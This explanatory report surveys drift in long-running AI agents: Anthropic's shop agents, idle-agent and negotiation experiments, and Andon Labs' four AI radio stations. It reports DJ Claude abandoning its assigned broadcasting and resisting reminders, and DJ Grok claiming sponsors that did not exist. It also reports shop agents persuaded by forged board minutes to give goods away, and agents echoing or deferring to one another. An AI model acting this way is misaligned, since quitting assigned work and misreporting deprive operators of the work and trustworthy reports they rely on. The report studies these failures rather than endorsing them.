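Anthropic says that "more aggressive prompting" eventually stopped most of Seymour's night-time rambling. This agrees with Bowman's view that directing the models to something else in the prompt is enough to prevent spiritual drift. But the company doesn't give the wording of the new prompts or the number of episodes before and after, and it switched the model from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during the same phase. Seymour's original instructions were also forceful and told it to be a ruthless manager, but it stopped acting like one within hours of conversation. Telling an agent to end a conversation once the business is done may work better than describing a tough character to it, though this is a guess.

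Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and delivery times grew longer, but the quotes were realistic. Such a procedure also adds outside information to the agent's context with every order, so the agent has less chance to build on its own claims. Andon Labs saw a similar effect when staff or well-meaning customers reminded an agent of its profit goal and asked whether its plan was feasible.

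Separate jobs also helped. Clothius made a profit on many of its products, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had its own work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Seymour's job, by contrast, was largely to talk to Claudius about Claudius's work.

Controlled experiments support some of this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager agent and eight programming agents, all running on the same model, build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had to weigh missed cases against cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when one agent built it alone. Neither a group chat nor having the agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. The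 most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one agent responsible for the whole system and permitted to change any part of it.

These experiments measured safety, not drift, but they give a reason to prefer written rules to more conversation. They also show a drawback of giving agents separate jobs, since agents that noticed a problem outside their own part often ignored it or explained it away. A shop that divides its work among agents still needs one agent responsible for the result. Seymour officially had that authority but didn't use it well.

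The remedies did not stop people from manipulating the shop, even when the agents kept to business. In November 2025 Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where Joanna Stern wrote about it in an article republished by To Vima. The older version, without a manager, had lost more than $1,000 by the time the newsroom switched to Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour as manager. Stern could read the private channel between the two agents, and she describes talk of promotions and revenue but no mysticism. The new pair refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter gave Claudius forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's powers and all selling for profit. Claudius passed on the news and Seymour went "into a tailspin". After talking it over with Claudius, Seymour accepted the coup, and everything was free again.

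### Whether the shared model was to blame

Anthropic says that Seymour had many of Claudius's blind spots, which it finds unsurprising because both ran on the same model. For example, when an engineer asked to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent objected until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either, but Seymour added no knowledge that Claudius lacked.

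Two papers support the remark. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, and do so substantially more often if they share a developer or a base architecture. In the mixed debate teams of *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents agreed more with agents from their own model family than with those from other families.

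A manager agent built on another company's model might not have held firm either. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten agents drawn from two different small open models. Their measured rates of sycophancy ranged from about 65% to 85%, close to the 73% to 86% for all-Qwen teams. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team was also less accurate than a team using only its better model. These agents were answering test questions, which is very different from managing a shop, but the results suggest that agents give in to each other even when they are built on different models. The benefit of mixing models may also shrink, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

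The information the manager received probably mattered as much as which model it was. In the newsroom coup, Seymour heard about the board from Claudius, which had already accepted the forgery, and then discussed it with Claudius. A different model would have received the same one-sided account. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that when people built up a false story over ten or more messages, Claude always ended up believing it. Claudius could unintentionally do the same to Seymour in the agents' private channel. A manager that checked sales records and documents itself, and exchanged only short messages with the shopkeeper, would have been harder to persuade.

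Later experience at the shop also suggests that the shared model was not the full explanation. Backlund told Latent Space that by mid-2026 both agents were running on a newer Sonnet model and had divided the work quite well. Seymour handled new projects, such as a mystery box for sale, while Claudius dealt with daily requests and quoted more sensible prices. They had also stopped agreeing about everything. Once, Seymour ordered Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius finished the checkout before reading the message. Seymour replied that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

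## September 2025 onward: experiments on idle agents and on agents that copy each other

Seymour Cash's shop ran only once, but in September 2025 researchers began publishing experiments that repeat the same setup many times. Some give agents no job and record what they do. Others give two agents opposing jobs and check whether each sticks to its own.

### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each with instructions that included "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles. In each cycle the agent could save and search notes, or write to a human operator who mostly just answered. What the agent wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next, so it was largely reading its own text.

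| Pattern | What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic production | Gave itself a project and worked through it | All three of GPT-5, all three of o3, one of Grok 4 |
| Methodological self-inquiry | Ran experiments on its own thinking | Two of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Grok 4 |
| Recursive conceptualization | Wrote philosophy about its own nature | All three of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Grok 4 |

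One o3 agent read about how ants mark good routes with scent and designed a search algorithm that adds a second scent for bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it traced the code in text and found four bugs. An Opus 4.1 agent began by calling itself "simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter". It then discussed the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after someone replaces every plank. After that, it moved on to theories of consciousness.

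Eleven of the 18 agents made themselves their subject. The setup probably encouraged this. The instructions said "You exist in cycles" and described the agent's memories, and the agents had nothing to work on except notes and messages to the operator. The Opus agents wrote to the operator about eight times per run and the o3 agents less than once, so the Opus agents had more conversation to build on. When one of them asked what would count as winning their exchange, the operator replied that it was not an infinite game "since I'm mortal", and the agent began discussing how finitude creates meaning. But when the operator challenged it about Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the same agent admitted a tendency towards "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories instead.

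Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs, but three runs is a small sample. If it did so in only 37% of all runs, the chance of seeing it three times in a row would still be about 5%, so the true share could be well under half. Szeider also kept the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, at 0.2 or lower, which makes repeated runs more alike.

After the tenth cycle, Szeider swapped the models behind the agents and asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). Grok 4 gave itself 1 after its own runs but averaged 9.3 after taking over Sonnet 4's runs. The average for o3 rose from 1 to 5.3 in the same way. The models may have been rating the record they were given rather than themselves. If they were rating themselves, they had adopted a claim about what they are from another model's record, which is a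 form of the inherited drift seen in the trading experiments.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen idle agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each alone on a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The harness opened every session with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, the harness prompted it to go on doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the harness restored the island and cleared the agent's context but kept its notes.

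The agents invented challenges for themselves. One hopped around a circle of eight blocks without touching the ground. Another checked its juggling record, found that the cubes had never been in the air, and started again under stricter rules. A third laid out a new picture in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly and a sailboat. The instructions described these agents as curious and easily bored, but five other agents without that description took up a similar range of activities, so the first group was probably not just acting out the description.

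The model changed along with the surroundings, so the comparison can't establish that Claude philosophises when it has only a notebook and plays when it has blocks. Early island runs do suggest that surroundings matter. Before the researchers sealed off the agents' computers, some agents worked out from nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began to write reflective notes about what it was testing. Sealing the computers fixed the problem.

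The OpenAI models also behaved differently in the two studies. In Szeider's study, GPT-5 always built something. On the island, only one of five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and the group spent more time than the Claude agents resting and tidying their files. So a rule such as "GPT models build and Claude models contemplate" doesn't hold across harnesses and model versions.

Some Claude agents also went idle. After finishing a spiral galaxy of blocks, one wrote "Resting on the edge of my galaxy" and answered each of the next prompts with a single full stop. Cloos and colleagues had introduced the hourly resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, even when the harness summarised their context. This may be the paper's most useful finding for people who run agents overnight. Restarting an agent from its notes is easy and also removes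 whatever tone has built up in the conversation.

### What idle behaviour says about a stalled job

Szeider presents the idle runs as a baseline for predicting what agents do when they are idle, when a task is ambiguous, or when they are recovering from an error. This seems reasonable for idle agents. In AI Village's free week in December 2025, two Claude models also chose philosophical correspondence, while GPT-5 cleared its inbox. The predictions about ambiguous tasks and error recovery are extrapolations, because none of the 18 agents had an assigned task.

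Suppose an agent has to issue forty refunds and the payment system fails after the tenth. Its context then contains thirty names, several complaints and a row of error messages, but no permission to do as it likes. The model continues that text, so it will most likely write more about refunds. This fits the earlier stalls, in which the shop manager that could not issue refunds and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not get its online shop to work, both wrote with growing alarm about the obstacle.

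An agent that finishes its job early is more like the idle agents, especially if its harness keeps prompting it, but its context is still full of the finished job and it may produce more of the same. An idle test can show what a model tends to write about when nothing else supplies a subject, but not how often a working agent reaches that point or whether it would leave a job to get there.

The island study offers some evidence on how agents return to work after being idle. After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 copies whose notes were blank. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 newcomers. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. After more than a day of games, the agents still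 took up assigned work, and they had learned something useful for most of the tasks.

False technical notes did more measurable harm here than play did. One agent had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a platform in its 30 hours or in the tests. Another believed that it had to throw blocks onto a tower instead of placing them. When the researchers deleted that belief from its files, it built taller towers.

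### A customer that starts to sell

Echoing is a failure in which an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its conversation partner's. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured it in more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent negotiating over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers combined 22 versions of the customer with three of the seller, for 66 configurations across these kinds of deal.

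In one hotel negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the customer and GPT-4o played the hotel. The hotel offered to add late checkout for $20, which raised the price to $160. The customer answered, "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you". It then listed the room's features as though presenting them to a guest and asked, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". The hotel then confirmed the booking at $160.

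The instructions printed for the hotel customer show what such a deal is worth to it. They set a budget of $150, with one point for every dollar below it, minus one for every dollar above, and three points for late checkout:

- Without late checkout, at $140: +10 points.
- With late checkout, at $160: −10 + 3 = −7 points.

By that scoring, the upgrade lowered the customer's score by 17 points. A customer that stayed in its role might have made the same mistake, so echoing may not fully explain it. But an agent speaking as a hotel clerk has little reason to object to the hotel's price.

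Echoing is a form of identity confusion, but about the agent's job rather than whether it has a body. Rates ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the model. Depending on the kind of deal, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. The kind of deal mattered a lot for some models, such as GPT-4o, which echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply deals. Larger models did not always echo less. The small Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 11.5%, lower than many larger models.

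Customer agents echoed more than seller agents did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data emphasises the company's side of such conversations. If so, "echoing" is partly the wrong name, because an agent that merely copied its partner should drift from seller to customer as readily as the other way round. A customer agent that asks whether it can help with anything else may be falling back into the helpful-assistant role that its developers trained into it. Petersson of Andon Labs gives the same explanation for the shop agents' habit of agreeing with each other.

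The measured rates of echoing depend on which model scores the conversations. GPT-4o, which did the scoring, matched human reviewers in 91% of 150 conversations. On another sample, it found echoing in 28% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 found it in 46%. The ranking of the tested models is probably more reliable than any single rate.

About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, so a company that counted only bookings would have noticed nothing wrong. But the researchers looked for echoing only in those conversations, so the study can't show whether echoing makes a negotiation more likely to fail.

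### Length, reasoning and a label on every message

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that usually ended before turn 10. Conversations with echoing ran slightly longer than those without (9.6 turns against 8.7). Shekkizhar and colleagues see the timing as a possible sign that the original instructions influence the agents less as text accumulates. The stage of the negotiation could also explain it. Deals close near the end, and the seller normally confirms the booking, so a customer agent has the most opportunity to take on the seller's role then. Separating the two explanations would require negotiations of very different lengths.

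Models that reason before they answer echoed only slightly less often than those that do not, in 32.8% of conversations compared with 37.7%. More reasoning effort did not lower the rate, which was 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high settings. In one supply negotiation, o3 at its highest setting was supposed to buy battery cells, but when the supplier gave a vague answer, it replied "Great news—we can meet your requirements" and offered to sell 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

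Sinha and colleagues had found that thinking models keeping a running total were largely unaffected by errors in their own history. The difference may be that a model can catch a wrong total by adding again, but a polite sales message contains no error to find unless the model checks which agent should be sending it.

Explicit instructions were not enough to prevent echoing either. Some prompts told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed about two thirds of the time. The researchers also restated the roles at intervals, which made the conversations disorderly.

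A structured response worked better. The agent had to fill in two fields, a short description of its role and then its message, and the harness passed only the message to the partner. Echoing fell to about 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Sonnet models. Gemini models could not combine the format with tools, so the 9% excludes the models that echoed most and is not directly comparable with the overall rates above. The remedy still makes sense, because models continue their own text and the last thing the agent writes before each message is now a correct statement of whom it represents.

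### Whether drift builds up or levels off

The echoing study records only whether an agent has left its role, while goal-drift studies measure how far an agent has moved from its assigned goal. In Arike and colleagues' trading simulation, four models from 2024 each completed 20 runs per condition. The messages favouring the opposite goal never ordered the agents to adopt it.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, where 1 is the maximum, while those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The models seem to have favoured cutting emissions, though pressure could move them towards either goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions called the assignment "your one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other goal. With those instructions, the best agent, a version of Claude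 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

Agents also drifted by doing nothing. In some runs they had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then switch back, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued it. Menon and colleagues saw a similar problem in newer models, which put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones.

The same researchers changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps but left the agent's earlier trades in the context. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Sonnet 4.5 with thinking and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one. An operator who gives a running agent a new assignment might therefore do better to start it fresh than to edit its instructions.

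Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off, whereas it should keep growing if each departure made the next one more likely. They tested three open models (Qwen2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) on two kinds of conversation. In one, the model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as three bullet points in an academic tone, while new requests pushed it to be chattier. In the other, the model played a customer of a shop or an airline.

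At every turn they compared the model's probabilities for its next words, q, with those of GPT-4.1, p, given the same conversation:

D = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y))

D is zero if the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the tested model favours words that GPT-4.1 considers unlikely. Over the eight turns it moved up and down without a steady rise. To estimate where it settles, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

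D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t)

The change averages zero when D equals −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so this level was about 20.4. Reminders of the task lowered it to 17.6, but for Llama 3.1 70B the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a force that pulls a straying model back. But b would also be about −1 if D were only random noise around a fixed average, with no such force. The values for Llama 3.1 70B are −1.05 and −1.01. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b is −2.44, which would multiply any deviation from the supposed level by 1 + b, or −1.44, every turn, so the deviation would swing wider instead of settling. The data support the simpler claim that drift did not accumulate over eight turns, but eight turns are far too few to rule out slow growth over hundreds.

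The evidence for reminders is better in the customer conversations. Two reminders of the goal, at turns 4 and 7, reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judging model's scores for how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Timing may matter as well as repetition. Shen and colleagues trained a supervising model to decide when a single search agent needed correction. It raised scores by 6.7 points while intervening less than once per task, compared with 1.8 points for the same supervisor without training.

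### How these studies would score a mystical message

Only Szeider recorded anything close to spiritual content, in a category that covers philosophy about the agent's own nature, whether mystical or not. The other studies measured different things, so they could have missed an agent writing about cosmic unity.

| Study | What it scored | Likely effect of a page of mystical verse |
|---|---|---|
| Szeider | The main pattern of each idle run | Would probably fall under recursive conceptualization |
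| Cloos and colleagues | Activities lasting at least five minutes | No category of its own |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Whether an agent took on its partner's role | None, unless it resembled the partner's role |
| Arike and colleagues; Menon and colleagues, in the trading runs | Where the agent put its money | None, if the agent bought and sold the right shares |
| Dongre and colleagues | Distance from GPT-4.1's likely wording | A higher score, with nothing to identify the cause |

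Even that higher score would depend on GPT-4.1 not drifting towards mysticism itself. It reads the same conversation as the tested model, so if the text drew both that way, the distance between them could stay small. On the island, several agents arranged their cubes into mandalas, which have religious uses in Hinduism and Buddhism. The researchers classed these as ground patterns, along with letters and spirals.

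None of these experiments therefore provides a rate comparable to the 13% of audits in which Claude Opus 4 reached the spiritual bliss attractor. Echoing rates are higher than 13% for several models, but the customer agents that echoed kept talking about rooms, cars and batteries.

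## December 2025 to May 2026: four radio stations run by AI models

In December 2025 Andon Labs gave each of four models an internet radio station and left them to broadcast day and night. Unlike the experiments on idle agents, this one produced counts of the spiritual words an agent used. At the peak of its devotional phase, the agent on Claude's station said "eternal" 3,182 times a day. When it took up politics on 8 January 2026, the count fell to 27 a day.

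### Four stations and one prompt

Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) quotes the prompt given to all four agents, which included the instruction "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit" and the sentence "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever." Each agent started with $20 to buy songs, and could also plan shows, reply to posts on X, look up the news, and check its finances and listener figures.

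For the first months, the harness ran each agent in a simple loop of picking a song, queuing it, writing commentary and checking X. The job had no end, so the agents could not finish early and fill the remaining time with talk, as the auditors of Claude Opus 4 apparently did. But each pass was much like the one before, and for months almost nobody was listening, so the agents got little new material from outside unless they searched for it.

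| Station | Agent | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | DJ Claude | Claude Haiku 4.5 until April 2026, then Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Backlink Broadcast | DJ Gemini | Gemini 3 Pro from 10 December, Gemini 3 Flash from 17 December, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 30 April |
| Grok and Roll Radio | DJ Grok | An earlier Grok model until May 2026, then Grok 4.3 |
| OpenAIR | DJ GPT | GPT-5.5 by May 2026 |

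Press reports confused the models. ThePrint's *Four chatbots ran radio stations for months. ‘DJ Claude’ tried to quit* (2026) and Gizmodo's *An Experiment Put LLMs in Charge of Radio Stations* both name Opus 4.7 as the model behind DJ Claude, then describe its attempt to quit. That attempt, the devotional phase and the turn to activism all happened while the station ran on Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, so they are weak evidence of how Opus 4.7 would behave.

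### How often DJ Claude said "eternal"

DJ Claude's use of "eternal" rose from 98 times a day to 1,251 by late December and later peaked at 3,182. It went from saying the word about every 15 minutes, on average, to every 27 seconds.

These counts don't include the total number of words spoken, so part of the rise could be because DJ Claude was talking more. For a rough comparison, DJ Gemini used its catchphrase 229 times a day in January, and soon afterwards the phrase appeared in about 99% of its commentary. If it said the phrase once each time it spoke, it spoke about 230 times a day. At that rate, DJ Claude would have said "eternal" about 14 times in every break between songs. The two agents may have spoken at different rates, but extra talk alone could hardly explain so much repetition.

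The prompt told all four agents that they would broadcast forever, which may have suggested the theme. Only DJ Claude is known to have become devotional, so the model probably contributed too. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* notes that a spiritual phase is not entirely new for Anthropic's models. The steep rise resembles the escalation Andon Labs had seen in its shops, although DJ Claude had no second agent to encourage it.

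Whether this was off-task drift is debatable. Andon Labs had asked for a personality, which a devotional host has, and human religious stations broadcast such talk all day. The agents were also supposed to make money, but only DJ Gemini closed a sponsorship deal in the first months, for $45, so devotion can't explain why DJ Claude didn't.

### The turn to politics

The devotional phase ended when DJ Claude took up the news that agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. DJ Claude named her on air and condemned the White House. On 8 January it played Lucy Dacus's "Night Shift" four times, and by 9 January it had spent the rest of its $37.50 budget on songs that suited the cause, including Bob Marley's "Get Up, Stand Up". It presented Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about refusing to be silent. On the eve of a large strike in Minneapolis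 on 23 January, it told federal agents that they still had time to refuse orders.

Andon Labs calls the choice of this event "probably arbitrary" and thinks a different news cycle would have produced the same radicalisation around another cause. Nobody can check this from a single run, but it fits how the agent worked. DJ Claude searched the web for something to talk about, found a dramatic story, and then continued from its own commentary on it.

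One news story cut the use of "eternal" in the broadcasts by more than 99% from its peak. This sudden switch suggests that devotion was not a stable attractor in Ko and Geiping's sense. If it had been, the broadcasts should have returned to it whatever the topic. The blissful conversations between copies of Claude may seem more stable partly because no news reaches them.

But counting one word exaggerates the change. DJ Claude had a new subject but kept much of its solemn tone. It introduced "Night Shift" on 8 January with the phrase "the sacred work of showing up" and went on to speak of bearing witness. News from outside had ended its talk of eternity, but it still tended to fix on one theme and intensify it. Andon Labs counted 20 uses of emphatic capitals, in words such as "CONFIRMED" and "RIGHT NOW", in the days after the shooting and 1,390 by mid-February.

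The new political theme was arguably worse for an operator. The talk of eternity had cost nothing, but during the political phase the model used up the station's money and addressed instructions to armed officials. A company that owned such a station would have been responsible for those instructions.

### Why DJ Claude tried to quit

DJ Claude also began to talk about trade unions, strikes and work-life balance, and to question its own working conditions. Andon Labs says that it struggled to keep the station running because the agent considered it inhumane to work around the clock. The best-documented attempt to quit came on 4 March, almost two months after the turn to politics. DJ Claude announced that it had been hosting for sixteen hours "into essentially complete silence". It said that the system kept telling it to make more programmes and that each time it thought it had stopped, it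 found another way to continue. It recommended several organisations that help detained immigrants, then declared the broadcast over.

Signing off was a clearer departure from the assigned work than the devotional phase, because it meant no longer doing the job. DJ Claude also had better reasons than the Vending-Bench agent that closed its business because it misunderstood a delivery. DJ Claude was right that it had almost no audience, and roughly right about the harness, which was built to keep it going. The conditions of the job seem to have triggered the refusal, after months of talk about workers' rights had given the agent words to describe them.

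Andon Labs added an automatic message that encouraged DJ Claude to carry on. The agent treated the message as coming from an authority figure and became more rebellious. Fixed reminders had also failed to bring agents back to work in Vending-Bench. A reminder that ignores an agent's objection gives it something more to object to, and an order to keep working fitted the theme of DJ Claude's weeks of protest songs.

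Gizmodo mentions another project in which Claude agents reacted to poor working conditions by challenging authority and supporting organised labour. The attempt to quit therefore looks less like a fluke, though the other project doesn't show how often a Claude agent with a less tedious job would do the same.

### The other three stations

DJ Gemini was arguably the best of the four at first. It introduced "Here Comes the Sun" by explaining that George Harrison had written it in Eric Clapton's garden while skipping a meeting. Within 96 hours of launch, it was running out of material and began pairing historical disasters with ironic songs. After describing the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha. The agent's written reasoning shows that it chose the song for the line "it's going down".

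After Andon Labs switched the station to Gemini 3 Flash, business jargon began to appear in DJ Gemini's commentary. The catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on 6 January. DJ Gemini was using it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January. By February, every commentary followed the same template, under one of eight show names that depended on the hour. This continued in about 99% of commentary for 84 days, and Andon Labs called it unbearable to listen to.

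DJ Gemini also began calling its listeners "biological processors". When its balance was too low to buy songs, it announced a "digital blockade" by corporate algorithms. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similarly blamed its misclicks in AI Village on an enemy.

DJ Grok failed to separate its private reasoning from what it said on air, so mathematical formatting code leaked into the broadcasts, and one segment consisted of the single word "post". It reported "fifty six degrees with clear skies" about every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. It also talked repeatedly about UFOs and boasted of sponsors that did not exist.

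DJ GPT stayed steady throughout. It wrote slow prose that resembled short stories, and mentioned producers and release years. It discussed the Minneapolis shooting in several broadcasts, but according to Gizmodo it never named the victim or went into the details. It mentioned real political figures and organisations 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in one day, while each of the other stations passed 100 mentions on several days.

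The Decoder also reports that DJ GPT's type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was 35%, well above the other stations' ratios. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat, so the comparison is fair only if the samples were equally long. Still, the figure is consistent with the other descriptions of the station.

### Whether spiritual talk was worse than other repetition

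| Agent | What it repeated | Reported frequency | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJ Claude | "Eternal" | Up to 3,182 times a day | About four weeks at most |
| DJ Gemini | "Stay in the manifest" | 229 times a day by 14 January | In about 99% of commentary for 84 days |
| DJ Grok | The same weather report | About 480 times a day | 84 days |
| DJ GPT | No comparable phrase | | |

Models from three of the four families became badly repetitive, but only DJ Claude became spiritual. Its spiritual phase was also the shortest, ending within about a month of the launch. DJ Gemini's use of its catchphrase grew in a similar way, nearly tripling in four days, although the phrase had no religious meaning. Both agents were probably continuing their own earlier output.

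How much harm the repetition could do depended on its content. A listener could ignore a remark about eternity, but might choose clothes based on a weather forecast that had not changed since winter. By that measure, the devotional phase was among the experiment's milder failures and less serious than the repeated forecast.

Repetition is also easier to detect than mysticism. A harness that counted phrases and rejected any used too often would have caught "eternal", the catchphrase and the weather report without interpreting them. Radio stations have used such rules for decades, for example to limit how often they play an artist. But a phrase count would not have caught the 4 March resignation or an invented sponsor.

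The comparison between models is much weaker than the comparison between kinds of talk. In *We let AIs run radio stations*, a Hacker News thread where Petersson answered questions as lukaspetersson, one reader objected that each station was a single run and could have developed as it did by chance. The objection is strong, because a model that became repetitive in half of all runs would still have an even chance of looking as steady as DJ GPT in a single run. Another reader suggested running two separate Claudes to see whether they would develop similar personalities, which would be a sensible next step.

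The prompt also makes failure harder to distinguish from success, because it included a request for a personality, and radio personalities normally have a slogan, regular shows and favourite subjects. DJ Gemini's eight named shows would be unremarkable on a human station if their content had differed. Agents that keep accounts or write software aren't encouraged to develop habits of speech, and they receive more varied results from their tools, so they may repeat themselves less.

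### New models, a new harness and an audience

Changing the model usually changed the problem. With Gemini 3 Flash, the host used jargon instead of telling the disaster stories. A listener who tried the station in May, after it moved to Gemini 3.1 Pro, thought it was quite good but complained that the host mentioned its tip jar almost every time it spoke.

DJ Claude has apparently been more stable since the switch to Opus 4.7 in April, according to The Decoder. But another listener in May heard a lot of union protest music and found the agent easy to steer into politics. The old theme may have persisted because DJ Claude had stocked the station's song library with protest songs in January. If so, an operator who replaces a model after an episode like this should also check what the old model left behind.

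Grok 4.3 went from too much talk to almost none. Only about 160 of its first 5,404 messages (3%) contained anything for broadcast, although Andon Labs thought these sounded more human than ever. Then it got stuck again. In May, listeners heard it announce Miles Davis's "All Blues" over and over in slightly different voices, and one still heard the announcement five hours after the first complaint. A reader's comment on SWLing Post (2026), a radio hobbyists' site, describes the station playing the same two-minute version of the Beatles' "Yesterday". One forum reader suspected the instructions had dropped out of a full context window. Petersson simply explained that Grok 4.3 was "not doing so well", and that Andon Labs wanted to measure the models and had no interest in perfecting the stations.

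The four stations' combined revenue had reached only a few hundred dollars by mid-May, according to Barrett Media (2026). Andon Labs blamed the weak business performance partly on the simple loop, and moved all four stations to the harness it uses for its shop, café and vending machines. That harness lets the agents send emails and work on longer tasks between broadcasts. The loop is also a plausible cause of the repetition, because it prompted the models for the same kind of text hundreds of times a day. But DJ GPT worked in the same loop without collapsing into repetition, so the loop can't be the only cause.

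The public launch on 14 May brought in thousands of listeners. What happened afterwards is hard to interpret because the harness and the models changed within weeks. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, gives the figures from Andon Labs' update of 7 July.

| Agent | Listening hours since launch | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJ Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | $0.24 |
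| DJ Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | $0.20 |
| DJ GPT | 4,300 | $586 | $0.14 |
| DJ Grok | 2,400 | $505 | $0.21 |

Publicity probably contributed more to the rise in revenue than the harness did. In May, Petersson described the agents' income as mostly donations. The agents could use the new tools to write software, buy advertising and email potential sponsors, but they mostly kept buying songs, talking and reacting to listeners.

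Listeners ended the silence that DJ Claude had complained about, but they also caused new problems. After someone paid DJ Grok one dollar, it treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Listeners persuaded DJ Gemini to change languages, and in one episode it broadcast a Nazi marching song before apologising. Andon Labs eventually paused DJ Grok's station because it had deteriorated so badly.

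DJ Claude had the largest audience, although an earlier version of it had tried to quit. DJ GPT, which had given the least trouble, came third in listening hours and earned the least per hour. Andon Labs observed that DJ Claude was warmer and often acknowledged individual listeners, while DJ GPT engaged with them less. The voices and music also differed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of personality.

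## 2026: whether newer models still drift, and which failures cost more

The shops and radio stations each involved a few models in a single run. Anthropic's audits cover more models, and since August 2025 the company has scored several for unprompted spiritual behaviour, meaning prayers, mantras or proclamations about the cosmos. The scores suggest that newer Claude models rarely do this, but part of the decline in scores seems to come from changes to the audits.

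### Spiritual behaviour in later Claude models

The table starts with Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.1 and continues with the company's later reports. The Mythos Preview entry comes from *Section 5*, a summary of that model's welfare assessment, and the Fable and Mythos 5.2 entry from Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentator's review of the system card.

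| Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Spiritual declarations rare, with no clear change from Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | No spiritual bliss attractor, and no other single attractor in long conversations |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Less spiritual behaviour than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No more spiritual behaviour than Opus 4.7 |
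| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Best overall audit scores up to then, which could hide a rise on any one measure |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | "Few surprises" in the welfare assessment as a whole |

The last two entries are too general to show whether spiritual behaviour rose or fell.

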